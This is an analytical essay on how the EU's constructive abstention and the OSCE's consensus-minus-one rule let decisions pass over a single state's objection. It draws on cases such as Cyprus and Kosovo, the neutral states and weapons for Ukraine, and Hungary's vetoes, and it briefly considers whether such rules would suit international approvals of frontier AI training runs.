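# Constructive abstention and consensus-minus-one: getting past a single veto, and whether the rules would suit approvals of frontier AI training

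## Unanimity, consensus and abstention in decisions among states

Some international organisations decide by majority. Others act only if no member objects, so one government can stop a measure that all the rest want. The European Union (EU) works this way in foreign policy, and so does the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states. Both have a rule that makes deadlock less likely. Constructive abstention lets an EU government that does not support a foreign-policy decision abstain without blocking it. Consensus-minus-one lets the OSCE's members act without the agreement of a state that has grossly broken its commitments.

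In 2026 a single government, Hungary's, held up a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine. EU leaders had agreed the previous December to borrow the money on the markets, and the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had promised not to stop the others as long as the three did not have to take part. In late January a Russian strike interrupted the pipeline that carries Russian oil across Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. Hungary accused Ukraine of dragging out the repairs and said it would block the loan until the oil flowed again (Spike, *Hungary says it will block the EU's $106 billion loan to Ukraine*, 2026). The oil came back in April, and the loan went through within a day or so. Ukraine had been at risk of running out of money as early as June, according to *Oil for a loan* (2026), an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research institute.

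Belgium had also used a veto. The EU first meant to use frozen Russian assets as collateral for the loan, but Belgium, where most of those assets are held, blocked the plan (Cook, Spike and Janicek, 2026, *EU approves a $106B loan package to help Ukraine*). Belgium at least objected to the measure under discussion, whereas Hungary held up the loan over a pipeline, even though it already had an exemption from the loan. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre, interviewed by Kiorri for *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*, thinks this was the first time a member state had vetoed something after agreeing not to.

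### Four terms

Unanimity is a voting rule under which a decision fails if any member votes against it. Under consensus, the chair puts a text to the meeting without a vote, and the text passes unless a member raises an objection and presents it as an obstacle to adoption.

The standard definition of consensus comes from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the Cold War forum that later became the OSCE. Thirty-five foreign ministers adopted its rules in Helsinki in July 1973, as the OSCE records in *Stage I of the CSCE*. The CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), which contains the rules, defines consensus as "the absence of any objection" that a representative both expresses and submits as an obstacle to the decision. A delegate can therefore complain at length about a text without blocking it, unless they submit the complaint as an obstacle.

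The *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) define consensus as the absence of any objection to a decision's adoption. A member that is not present does not count as objecting. Members can also agree, by consensus, to use a silence procedure, in which a draft passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision by objecting or voting against it. Every member has a veto under unanimity or consensus, while only the five permanent members have one in the UN Security Council.

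Simple abstention means voting neither for nor against. In the EU it does not prevent unanimity, so 26 votes in favour and one abstention are enough to adopt a decision. Abstaining lets a state show distance from the decision, but the state is still bound by it like the others. Under consensus, a state cannot abstain because there is no vote. A state with doubts can object or stay silent, and the rules treat silence as agreement. The most it can add is a written statement of how it interprets the decision.

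### Why states keep the veto, and what it costs them

Early international organisations voted by unanimity because governments held that imposing a decision on a state against its will violated its sovereignty. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, traces how the rule then loosened. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries found unanimity impractical, and their remits were narrow enough for states to give up the veto. After the Second World War, about 45% of intergovernmental organisations voted by majority, 35% by unanimity and 20% with weighted votes. Smaller organisations and those that deal with security are still the most likely to require unanimity.

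This pattern reflects a trade-off that Forethought takes from the legal scholars Posner and Sykes. Requiring a larger share of members to agree makes decisions harder to reach, but it also makes it harder for a majority to exploit a minority. A state that expects to be in the minority will join a body if it has a veto, but may well refuse otherwise.

Consensus also helps give states equal standing. The 1973 rules required the CSCE's states to take part "in conditions of full equality". San Marino paid 0.2% of the conference's costs and the Soviet Union 8.8%, but either could block a decision. Small EU members still connect the veto with equal standing. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (2026) reports that Germany's campaign against vetoes irritates them because they regard unanimity as a possible lifeline.

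Consensus also prevents states from claiming that they never agreed to a commitment. Schlager's *The Consensus Rule* (2020), a brief for the US Helsinki Commission, makes this its main argument for consensus, noting that every OSCE state either took part in the original decision or accepted all existing commitments when it joined. The argument is especially strong in the OSCE because its decisions are politically but not legally binding, so a government's consent is the main basis for holding it to them.

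The first drawback is delay. The pipeline dispute held up the Ukraine loan for about two months, and other measures have waited much longer. EU states did not reach a political agreement to release €6.6 billion in military aid for Ukraine until 25 September 2026. Κωστάκη (2026) dates the Hungarian veto on that money to spring 2023 in *Άρση Ουγγρικού βέτο για 6,6 δισ. ευρώ στρατιωτικής βοήθειας ΕΕ*, a report for the Cyprus News Agency.

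The number of formal vetoes understates how often one state blocks a decision, because a threat is often enough. *The Consensus Rule* explains that the OSCE chair may shelve an important decision as soon as one state signals that it will object, so the proposal never comes up for discussion. States that do object formally usually do so in private.

Governments also engage in hostage-taking, blocking one thing to obtain another. Nguyen told Kiorri that governments use vetoes "as political leverage for unrelated goals", such as unlocking EU funds or pleasing voters at home. Patrick Müller, a political scientist in Vienna, added that Hungary tried to hide the link between its vetoes and what it wanted in return, and that conceding to a hostage-taker gives governments a reason to try again. If he is right about Hungary, the reasons a state gives for its objection are weak evidence of its motives.

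This makes the veto hard to reform fairly. A government that blocks a decision because it sincerely thinks it would be disastrous casts the same vote as one that blocks it to get its oil back, so a rule that makes the veto less useful for bargaining also weakens sincere objections.

Abolishing the veto outright is nearly impossible under an organization's own rules. The EU treaties contain clauses that would switch some decisions to majority voting, but every government must agree to activate them, and none has been used since they were introduced in 2009. The CSCE's founders likewise required consensus to change the consensus rule. Reformers have therefore turned to devices that keep the veto but discourage its use. In September 2026 eleven governments, including France, Germany and Spain, wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, to demand an end to what Euronews' *11 EU countries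 demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) called obstructive vetoes. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes their letter as saying that a culture of consensus that prevents action leaves the EU with "legitimacy but no strength".

EU governments were asked to abstain constructively instead of vetoing, and to stop tying foreign-policy decisions to "substantially unrelated" issues. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026) accepts that both would be good diplomatic practice, but denies that either can replace a government's right to refuse a position it considers contrary to a vital interest. That seems correct, because an opt-out does not help a government that objects to the decision being made at all. Abstention does help when a government can accept a decision as long as it takes no part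 in it, and there are plenty of such cases. In November 2026, with Viktor Orbán out of office in Hungary, several other prime ministers wanted to opt out of a new €45 billion loan to Ukraine, according to The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe’s Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026).

### Stepping aside, and being left out

Rules that let a decision pass over a disagreement look much alike from a distance. Five questions bring out the differences:

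1. Who triggers the rule, the dissenting state or the others?
2. Does the state's objection still stop the decision?
3. Does the decision bind the dissenting state once it has passed?
4. Must that state help to pay for the decision, or refrain from obstructing it?
5. Does anyone record the state's reasons, and does anyone have to answer them?

A dissenting state here is any state that disagrees with a proposed decision, however it then acts. In the EU, such a state can choose simple abstention, which lets the decision pass and leaves the state with the same obligations as those that voted yes.

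The fifth question gets less attention than the others, but the OSCE's written statements show why it matters. Under a provision that dates from 1973, any state may attach a formal reservation or an "interpretative statement" to a decision. Such a statement does not limit the consensus or release the state from any commitment. Richard Müller, in *Interpretative Statements at the Permanent Council*, counted 79 such statements attached to the 463 decisions that the OSCE's weekly council took between 1994 and 2001. In 43 of them, he found a more or less open attempt to modify what the council had just agreed. Only eight challenged another delegation's statement.

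In a 2001 dispute over how to share the cost of large missions, Kazakhstan wrote that it did not consider itself bound by the criteria in the decision. The United States rejected that statement and a similar one from Russia but did not reply to Turkey's, for reasons Müller could not discover. Müller worked at the US mission, and he lists no American statements in his category of harmful ones. A dissenting state can thus put its reasons on record at the OSCE, which has had to publish them with the decision since the 2006 rules, but other delegations choose whether to reply.

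Put to the EU's and the OSCE's special rules, the five questions get very different answers.

| Question | Constructive abstention (EU) | Consensus-minus-one (OSCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it? | The dissenting state, by a formal declaration | The other states, against a state that they hold to be in gross breach |
| Does the objection still stop the decision? | No, unless enough other states step aside as well | Not if it comes from the accused state; anyone else's still does |
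| Does the decision bind the state? | The state need not apply it, but accepts that it commits the EU | The others may take only political steps that apply outside the state's territory |
| Must the state pay, or refrain from obstructing? | It must not obstruct; what it pays depends on the measure | The rule imposes neither duty |
| Does anyone record and answer its reasons? | The declaration is formal, but nobody has to answer it | The rule makes no provision for this |

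A state chooses constructive abstention for itself. In 2022 Ireland, Austria and Malta did not want to pay for weapons for Ukraine but did not want to prevent others from paying, so they abstained and the weapons were sent. Nobody had accused them of anything, and they could have voted no. Because abstaining is voluntary, the rule does not stop a government from using its veto to extract concessions, since a government that wants to do so will not abstain.

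Consensus-minus-one lets states act against one of their number without its consent. OSCE states have used it once, in July 1992, to suspend Yugoslavia, which had not agreed to stand aside, according to the OSCE's own account of how it takes decisions. The rule does not let a third state with doubts stand aside either. That state must object, which blocks the measure, or go along with it. An accused government therefore needs only one ally to prevent action, and *The Consensus Rule* gives this as a reason why the 1992 case has not been repeated, since countries can usually find at least one. It also mentions a reluctance to escalate against a state that the organisation exists to keep engaged.

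States that agreed to control the growth of artificial intelligence together would also have to choose between these rules. Under some proposals, a body of states would decide whether to allow an AI training run (the large computation that produces a new model) that exceeds an agreed limit, a decision known as a scale-up approval. If every member had a veto, any of them could block a run over an unrelated dispute, but if objectors abstained instead, a state that thought the run dangerous would let it proceed and still face the consequences.

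## How constructive abstention works in the EU treaty

The rule known as constructive abstention is in Article 31(1) of the Treaty on European Union (2020), although the EU treaties do not use that name. The article sets out how governments take decisions in the Common Foreign and Security Policy, which covers sanctions, diplomatic positions, and civilian and military missions abroad. Its decisions come from the Council, where each government has one minister, or from the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet. Both act unanimously unless the treaty provides otherwise.

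### Abstaining, with and without a declaration

When a decision requires unanimity, a single minister can defeat it by voting against it. A minister can also simply abstain, which does not prevent unanimity under Article 238(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016), the second of the EU's two main treaties. Bartoloni (2022), in *Simple Abstention and Constructive Abstention in the Context of International Economic Sanctions*, compares such an abstention to being outvoted in a majority decision, because the government has made a political point but the decision still binds it.

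A formal declaration changes the state's legal position. Article 31(1) prescribes neither the form nor the content of the declaration. Bartoloni, a professor of EU law, sees it as a chance for the state to explain itself.

Once a state has made the declaration, it "shall not be obliged to apply the decision". If the Council sends a military mission to train another country's soldiers, for example, the abstaining state does not have to send instructors.

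In return, the state accepts that the decision commits the Union. EUR-Lex's *Abstention, constructive (positive abstention)*, a glossary entry on the EU's legal website, gives the example of a proposal to condemn a non-EU country. A government that abstained constructively would not have to apply the decision, but the condemnation would still be the EU's official position. The lawyers Wessel and Böttner, whom Bartoloni quotes, conclude that the declaration therefore does not completely free a state from the decision's binding effect.

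The state must also refrain from any action "likely to conflict with or impede" what the EU does on the basis of the decision. The word "likely" means that an action can breach this duty before it does any damage. The article covers actions and does not mention criticism, so a minister could presumably keep calling the training mission a mistake. Closing the country's airspace to the mission's aircraft would be much harder to defend.

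The other governments, in turn, have a duty to respect the abstaining state's position. The treaty does not define this duty, but the natural reading is that they should not press the state to join in or punish it for staying out. Both duties probably depend more on good faith than on judges, since the EU's Court of Justice has only limited jurisdiction over foreign-policy decisions.

### From Amsterdam to Lisbon

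The EU acquired a common foreign policy with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Bartoloni thinks governments accepted it only because it did not involve majority voting. They soon began to look for ways to make it less rigid. Piris and Maganza, two lawyers from the Council's legal service, write in *The Amsterdam Treaty* (1998) that a Reflection Group of foreign ministers' representatives debated options for a new treaty in 1995. According to a 1996 statement to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, several of the proposals shared the idea that the EU would respond better to international challenges if it relaxed the consensus rule, through either majority voting or "voluntary abstention". Consensus minus one was also suggested, but it was not included in the foreign-policy chapter.

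Governments signed the Treaty of Amsterdam on 2 October 1997, and it came into force on 1 May 1999, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty of Amsterdam* (1999). The treaty let groups of willing states cooperate more closely in certain fields, but it had no such rules for foreign policy. The Irish government's White Paper explained that constructive abstention made them unnecessary, according to The Irish Times' *Qualified majority voting extended*. The Treaty of Lisbon later extended closer cooperation to foreign policy, which suggests that constructive abstention had not fully met the need.

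Most of the wording dates from the Amsterdam version of the Treaty on European Union (1997), which already contained the declaration, the release and the duties on both sides. The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, changed the threshold at which constructive abstentions block a decision. Under the Amsterdam rule, a decision failed if the states making declarations held more than a third of the Council's weighted votes. Larger states had more votes and there was no minimum number of states, so a few large ones could block a decision together. Since Lisbon, abstentions block a decision only if the states making declarations make up at least a third of the members and have at least a third of the EU's population.

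### The one-third limit in numbers

A third of the 27 member states is nine. The obvious population figures to use are those the Council updates every year for its majority votes. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the EU's population for 2026 as 452,162,974, a third of which is about 150.7 million. Only abstentions with a formal declaration count towards the limit.

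The table applies both tests to some possible groups of abstaining states.

| States making a declaration | Number of states | Population | Share of EU population | Is the decision defeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, Austria and Malta | 3 | 15.2 million | 3.4% | No |
| The nine smallest states | 9 | 19.8 million | 4.4% | No |
| The 21 smallest states | 21 | 134.8 million | 29.8% | No |
| Germany and France | 2 | 152.1 million | 33.6% | No |
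| The eight largest states | 8 | 347.5 million | 76.8% | No |
| Germany, France and the seven smallest states | 9 | 162.6 million | 36.0% | Yes |

Nine small states fall far short of the limit. No group can reach it without at least one of the six most populous members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Romania). If Romania is the only one of the six to abstain, at least 18 of the 21 smaller states must abstain too.

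Because a group must pass both tests, the limit allows some strange results. Twenty-one governments could abstain, and the other six could commit the EU. Or the eight largest states could abstain, and the other nineteen, with less than a quarter of the population, could adopt the decision. Neither is likely, because a large state that disliked a decision that much would just vote against it.

A decision can therefore pass with much less support than two-thirds of the states and two-thirds of the population, as the table shows. It can also fail with much more, since a single vote against defeats it even if the other 26 states are in favour. *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks* (2026), by the Jacques Delors Institute, a think tank, is not quite right to treat the limit as a kind of "super-qualified majority", under which a decision passes if two-thirds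 of the states, with two-thirds of the population, approve it.

A government that wants to stop a decision therefore cannot rely on the limit. It would need at least eight other governments, with large enough populations, to make the same declaration, whereas it can block the decision alone by voting against it.

### Who pays

A government that abstains constructively on an EU civilian mission still helps to pay for it. Under Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU budget pays for foreign policy by default. Every member state finances that budget, and the article provides no refund for states that abstain.

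The EU budget cannot pay for operations with military or defence implications, so the member states pay for them in proportion to their gross national product, unless they unanimously choose another method. A state that has made a formal declaration does not have to contribute. This exemption also dates from Amsterdam.

The Council can also decide unanimously to keep other spending out of the EU budget, and the treaty contains no exemption for that spending. This matters for military aid, which governments finance through the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the budget with a ceiling of €17.04 billion for 2021 to 2027. Article 5 of the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/509* (2021) sets the Facility's own rules on abstention.

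For military operations, Article 5 repeats the treaty's exemption. For aid to another country's armed forces, it exempts an abstaining state only if the aid includes equipment designed to deliver lethal force. The state must then make an additional contribution to other aid that contains no such equipment. Ireland, for example, could abstain from a decision to supply shells and pay nothing towards them, but it would have to pay more towards aid such as medical kit. If the aid is not lethal, a state pays its share whether it abstains or not.

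Under the current text, which dates from December 2024, the abstention also leaves the budget for the lethal aid unchanged, because the other states have to make up the difference. A government can therefore abstain to avoid paying for weapons, but abstaining will not reduce what the recipient country gets.

A state that abstains and does not contribute to a measure also loses its vote on how to finance it. The state may still attend when the committee that runs the Facility discusses the financing.

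### Sanctions, where stepping aside hardly works

The EU needs two legal acts to impose economic sanctions. The Council first adopts a foreign-policy decision by unanimity. It then adopts a regulation containing the detailed trade and financial bans. The regulation needs only a qualified majority, under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

Constructive abstention releases a state from the foreign-policy decision, and Bartoloni asks whether it also releases the state from the regulation. Read literally, Article 31(1) covers only foreign-policy decisions, so the regulation would bind the abstaining state even if that state had voted against it. The state would then be free to import Russian steel under the decision, but the regulation would forbid it.

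The literal reading has support in case law. In its 2011 *Bank Melli* judgment, the Court of Justice treated the two acts as autonomous, each with its own procedure. Bartoloni objects that they are autonomous only in form, because they impose the same bans, and that it makes little sense for a state to be both bound and not bound by the same ban.

Bartoloni finds support in a later judgment, *Bank Refah* (2020). People and firms could already claim damages for harm caused by a sanctions regulation. The Court held that they could also claim for harm caused by the foreign-policy decision, because a coherent system of judicial protection should not leave a gap between the two acts. Bartoloni infers that the acts form a single regime. She argues that if remedies that belong to the regulation extend to the decision, then mechanisms that belong to the decision, including constructive abstention,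 should extend to the regulation.

A sceptical judge might give that inference little weight, because *Bank Refah* protected individuals against the EU and did not concern releasing governments from EU law.

 Her practical conclusion does not depend on it, though.

If the release does cover the regulation, the abstaining state may import goods that the rest of the EU has banned. Those goods can then move freely through the single market to the other 26 states, and the ban stops working. But the abstaining state has also accepted a duty not to impede EU action, which Bartoloni calls the duty of loyal cooperation. She sees two ways to satisfy it. The abstaining state could take other measures to make up for not applying the ban, which comes close to applying it. Or the other states could restrict trade in the banned goods with the abstaining state, which she thinks EU law would allow on grounds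 of public policy. That would put barriers back inside the single market, and it fits poorly with the duty to respect the abstaining state's position.

The state therefore ends up applying the sanctions whether or not the release covers the regulation. If it doesn't, the regulation binds the state directly, and if it does, the duty of loyal cooperation has much the same effect. Bartoloni concludes that the two forms of abstention are nearly equivalent for sanctions, since both let a government express dissent without escaping the measure. She suggests that this may be why governments unhappy with sanctions tend to choose simple abstention, as Belgium did in October 2022, or to bargain for exceptions.

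Weapons for Ukraine raised no such difficulty, because a few states' refusal to pay did not stop the others from sending them. Constructive abstention works well only when the others can carry out a decision without the abstaining state's cooperation.

### When a government has to give reasons

Under Article 31(1), a government can vote against a proposal or make a formal declaration without giving a reason. The treaty requires reasons only in Article 31(2), which covers the exceptional cases where the Council decides foreign policy by qualified majority, normally at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the population.

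The Council can vote by qualified majority in four cases: when it acts on strategic interests that the European Council has defined, when it acts on a proposal that the European Council requested from the EU's foreign policy chief, when it implements an earlier decision, and when it appoints a special representative. In the first three, governments have usually agreed on the general direction already.

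A government can still stop the vote by declaring that it intends to oppose the decision "for vital and stated reasons of national policy". The foreign policy chief then consults the government closely to look for a solution it can accept. If that fails, the Council can, by qualified majority, ask for the matter to go to the European Council, which decides by unanimity. The objecting state can veto the decision there, but by then it has had to state its reasons and discuss them with the foreign policy chief.

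The Lisbon Treaty made this brake somewhat harder to use by requiring "vital" reasons, where the Amsterdam version required only "important" ones, and by adding mediation. But the article gives no one the power to rule that a government's reasons are not vital, so a determined government can probably use the brake for any reason. It must still state its reasons, which lets the other governments answer them. A body judging whether an AI training run was dangerous would need at least stated reasons from any state that objected, and constructive abstention does not require them.

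Article 31(3) contains the foreign-policy passerelle (French for "footbridge"), one of the clauses that allow a switch to majority voting if every government agrees. It allows the European Council to extend qualified majority voting to further areas of foreign policy without amending the treaty.

In April 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, again challenged the unanimity rule. The Jacques Delors Institute reports that most governments have so far resisted making routine use of the treaty's existing ways around it. They fear losing their own vetoes later. They also worry that if majority voting became normal, disputes over the details of each measure would overload the European Council.

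Article 31(4) rules out both majority voting under Article 31(2) and the passerelle for decisions with military or defence implications, but it does not rule out constructive abstention. This makes constructive abstention the only device in Article 31 that lets other governments go ahead with a military mission or a shipment of weapons while a dissenting state stays out.

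## When EU governments have stood aside and when they have vetoed

No government seems to have used constructive abstention for almost nine years after it became available. Cyprus was the first, in February 2008, over a mission to Kosovo. The next known cases came in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and declarations have since become fairly routine. All of these abstentions concern missions or military aid, where the other governments can supply the people and money themselves.

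### Cyprus and the Kosovo mission

The EU set up EULEX Kosovo, a civilian mission, to support Kosovo's police, courts and customs service. The Council of the European Union's *Council Joint Action 2008/124/CFSP* (2008) established it on 4 February 2008, thirteen days before Kosovo declared independence from Serbia. Five EU states (Cyprus, Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Spain) still do not recognise that independence. This timing let governments approve the mission without taking a position on independence.

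Only Cyprus formally declared an abstention. *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy* (Fiott and Tercovich, 2023), a study for the European Parliament, links its position to the north of the island, where a Turkish-backed administration declared independence in 1983. Cyprus wanted the UN Security Council to give the mission an explicit mandate, but the other four non-recognising states were willing to go ahead without one. As soon as Cyprus looked isolated in the Council meeting, it agreed to abstain instead of vetoing. It also wanted to repair its relations with the EU, which were damaged in 2004 when Greek Cypriots rejected a UN plan to reunite the island.

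Cyprus stood aside but never got the Security Council mandate it had asked for. The mission grew to about 3,000 staff, and Fiott and Tercovich found that the lack of Cypriots did not unduly affect its launch, staffing or resources. In 2016, after a Greek diplomat became head of the mission, Cyprus softened its position and sent one police officer.

Spain, by contrast, voted for the mission and contributed nothing to it. Romania voted for it, sent staff, and pulled out in 2011 because other EU states would not let it into the Schengen area of passport-free travel. So a yes vote did not guarantee more help than an abstention. Abstaining mostly gave Cyprus a way to avoid endorsing the mission.

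The account of Cyprus's motives is second-hand. Fiott and Tercovich asked nine national officials for interviews, and only two, both Belgian, agreed. Still, the account fits their point, taken from earlier research, that Cyprus tended not to veto a decision when it was the only country against it.

### Neutral states and weapons

The Council agreed to finance weapons for Ukraine on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion. It used a written procedure, according to the Council of the European Union's *Monthly summary of Council acts* (2022), and adopted a separate measure for other military support the same day. Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are all militarily neutral, constructively abstained on the weapons measure but took part in the other one.

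They had prepared for this well before the war. Ireland and several like-minded states secured the right to abstain from lethal aid when governments negotiated the European Peace Facility, the fund that pays for it, according to an Irish government statement published by the Oireachtas (2022). All three set out their positions when the Council created the Facility in March 2021. When the Council had to decide about Ukraine, the other governments already knew what the three would do and had rules for sharing the cost.

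The declarations are short. The Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2022) for 23 May contain three, which the governments made when the Council amended the aid. Austria called the decision "sensitive for the specific character of her security and defence policy". Ireland gave no reason, but referred to its statement of March 2021. Malta recalled that it had reserved the right to abstain. Austria and Malta called their extra payments towards non-lethal aid voluntary, although the Facility's rules require them.

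The three objected to taking part in sending weapons to Ukraine. None argued that sending them was a mistake, and there is no sign that any of them thought so. This made the abstentions easy for everybody, since the others could send the weapons as planned without having to defend the decision.

The same three governments made similar declarations in 2024 on lethal aid to Moldova, according to the Council of the European Union's *Decizia Consiliului privind o măsură de asistență* (2024). Ireland again named a non-lethal measure it would rather pay for. Their abstentions follow from a standing policy on weapons that applies regardless of who receives them.

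### Hungary stands aside

Hungary's abstentions are harder to interpret. On 17 October 2022 foreign ministers set up a mission to train around 15,000 Ukrainian soldiers on EU territory, and only Hungary did not vote for it. Hungarian Politics, a news site, reported that Péter Szijjártó, then foreign minister, said Hungary would neither send trainers nor contribute to the costs. On the same day Hungary voted for new EU money for arms deliveries.

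Szijjártó apparently gave no reason at his press conference. But Hungary Today reported that he abstained because the mission risked escalating the war, and China Daily (2022) quoted him making the same point in a video message.

Abstaining is an odd response to that danger. If training Ukrainian soldiers made a wider war more likely, Hungary, which borders Ukraine, would be exposed whether or not any of the instructors were Hungarian. The abstention spared Hungary a participation cost, which a state suffers by taking part in a decision or being bound by it. Escalation would be an external cost, which a state suffers because others carry out the decision, so abstaining does not avoid it. Hungary either thought the risk was small or had given up on preventing it.

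Hungary abstained again in 2023, this time over ammunition. In the Hungarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Hungary will not participate in the arms transfers to Ukraine*, Szijjártó said Hungary would constructively abstain from two proposals worth €1 billion each. One would pay for artillery ammunition from national stocks, and the other for ammunition that EU states would buy jointly. Hungary's share of the Facility is about 1%, or roughly €10 million for each proposal, and it wanted that money to go to stability in the Western Balkans and to reducing migration.

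The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023) shows that the Council amended the lethal aid on 13 April 2023 with four abstentions, from Austria, Hungary, Ireland and Malta. Hungary's declaration is the barest, with no reason for abstaining and only a notice that Hungary will choose another measure to pay for. Austria and Malta each promised not to impede the EU's action, while Ireland and Hungary did not, although the treaty imposes that duty on them too.

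### The price of having abstained

A year later, the other governments used Hungary's abstention against it. The EU had frozen the assets of Russia's central bank and wanted to spend the profits from them on Ukraine. On 21 May 2024 the Council adopted two decisions about the profits (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Hungary voted for the one that set the rules for directing the money to Ukraine and constructively abstained from the one that allocated it.

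On 21 June the committee that runs the Facility allocated the first instalment to Ukraine's armed forces, and found that Hungary could not vote on this because it had abstained in May. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, defended the manoeuvre in an interview with the Financial Times. European Pravda's *EU creates loophole to circumvent Hungary's veto on support for Ukraine* (2024) quotes him as saying that Hungary, having abstained, "should not be part of the decision to use this money".

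The EU approved about €1.4 billion in military aid to Ukraine without Hungary's consent. Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, called this a shameless breach of the rules, according to Telex's *EU approves new military aid to Ukraine without Hungary's consent* (2024). He complained that the Council's lawyers and some member states had treated an abstention from the first vote as grounds for ignoring Hungary's right to decide.

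Borrell's argument has some force, since a state that pays nothing towards a measure has a weak claim to decide how others spend on it. But the episode also gives governments a reason to veto rather than abstain. A government may be willing to let one decision pass but still hope to influence the ones that follow from it, and it could lose that influence by abstaining.

### How often governments have abstained

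Governments have used constructive abstention on at least seven decisions, according to the combined evidence of declarations in the Council's papers, the Court's account and reports of the training mission. Kiorri writes that they have used it twice, citing Cyprus in 2008 and the three neutral states in 2022. That may be a fair count of the best-known episodes up to 2022, but it is far too low for decisions overall.

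| Date | States that abstained | Subject of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2008 | Cyprus | Civilian mission in Kosovo |
| 28 February 2022 | Austria, Ireland, Malta | Weapons for Ukraine |
| 23 May 2022 | Austria, Ireland, Malta | Amendment to the weapons aid |
| 17 October 2022 | Hungary | Training mission for Ukrainian soldiers |
| 13 April 2023 | Austria, Hungary, Ireland, Malta | Further amendment, for ammunition |
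| 21 May 2024 | Hungary | Allocation of profits from frozen Russian assets |
| May 2024 | Austria, Ireland, Malta | Weapons for Moldova |

That makes 16 abstentions by five governments. The real total is probably higher. For instance, the Council also amended the weapons aid for Ukraine in April 2022 and February 2023, and the neutral states had good reason to repeat their declarations each time.

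No more than four states abstained from any of these decisions. Reaching the one-third limit takes nine, so the limit has not mattered in any known case.

### Orbán leaves the room

In December 2023 EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine while Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, was out of the room. About three hours into the discussion, the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had suggested in front of the other leaders that Orbán might step outside, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary Skips Vote on Ukraine's EU Accession*. An absent leader does not prevent unanimity, so the other 26 could adopt the decision.

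This was not constructive abstention, though people sometimes confuse the two. Article 31(1) did not apply, because admitting new members is not part of the Common Foreign and Security Policy. Orbán made no formal declaration and accepted no duty to stay out of the way afterwards. His political director, Balázs Orbán, pointed out to Hungarian journalists that leaders had decided only in principle, and that accession would require at least 70 more unanimous decisions. He was more or less announcing that Hungary might impede what followed, which a constructive abstention would have forbidden.

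Balázs Orbán also told the journalists that Hungary had not blocked the decision, but that responsibility for it lay only with the other 26. This is hard to accept, because Viktor Orbán knew that the decision would fail if he stayed and objected, and that it would pass if he left. Leaving allowed him to avoid approving the decision, but his departure was as necessary to the result as any of the 26 votes.

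At the same summit he vetoed €50 billion for Ukraine. He argued that opening talks did not in itself hurt Hungary, because there would be later chances to intervene, whereas sending Hungarian money to Ukraine would hurt it "immediately". Walking out would not have prevented that, since Hungary would still have been liable for its share.

### Vetoes where abstention was possible

In spring 2023, around the time it stood aside over ammunition, Hungary began blocking other payments from the same fund. By June 2024 its veto was holding up seven legal acts and about €6 billion, according to Borrell's remarks in *Foreign Affairs Council*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Telex put the sum at €6.6 billion.

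Experts have long suspected Hungary of using its vetoes to gain leverage over the other governments, which abstaining would not have provided. That explanation fits the facts of this veto better than the alternatives do. Hungary didn't need a veto to protect its own money, because it could have abstained and redirected its 1%, as it had just done. Opposition to arming Ukraine doesn't explain the veto either, because Hungary had let the ammunition go through. The €90 billion loan in 2026 is an even clearer case, since Hungary blocked it despite already having an exemption.

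Cyprus, too, has both stood aside and vetoed. In August 2020 EU foreign ministers announced that they would sanction those responsible for violence in Belarus after its disputed presidential election. On 21 September Cyprus refused to approve the sanctions. Fiott and Tercovich report that it did not object to the sanctions themselves, but wanted matching ones against Turkey, which was drilling illegally for gas in the eastern Mediterranean.

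Cyprus gave way on the night of 2 October. In exchange, EU leaders issued a statement backing Cyprus and Greece and warning Turkey of punitive measures if the drilling continued. This was less than Cyprus had demanded, but more than it got by abstaining in 2008.

Because of the delay, allies who had hoped to act together with the EU went ahead without it on 29 September. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had already imposed their own sanctions on 31 August. Latvia's foreign minister called Cyprus's behaviour hostage-taking.

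Cyprus was alone both when it abstained in 2008 and when it vetoed in 2020, so being alone cannot explain why governments abstain. It had more sympathy in 2020, because several governments shared its worries about Turkey and France had just sent an aircraft carrier to the region. A lone government can perhaps hold out longer if the others think its underlying complaint is fair.

In 2017 Greece blocked an EU statement on human rights in China. In May 2021 one government blocked a statement on Hong Kong, where China had imposed a harsh national security law. The EU had already issued five statements on the subject. In August 2026 Slovenia blocked a statement criticising Israeli settlement plans in the West Bank, as Euractiv reported.

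A government gains almost nothing by abstaining from a statement, because a statement requires no troops or money for it to withhold. The statement is still issued on behalf of the whole EU, so a government that objects to it has to block it. To avoid such vetoes, the foreign policy chief or the Commission could issue human rights statements without going through the Council, an option Fiott and Tercovich think deserves study.

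These cases suggest that governments abstain when they object mainly to taking part themselves and want nothing else from the others, and veto when they object to the EU's planned action or want a concession. Hungary's abstention over the training mission does not fit this pattern well if its stated fear of escalation was sincere. It is also the only one of these abstentions where the government called the decision dangerous, and abstaining did nothing about the danger.

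### What the Parliament's study found

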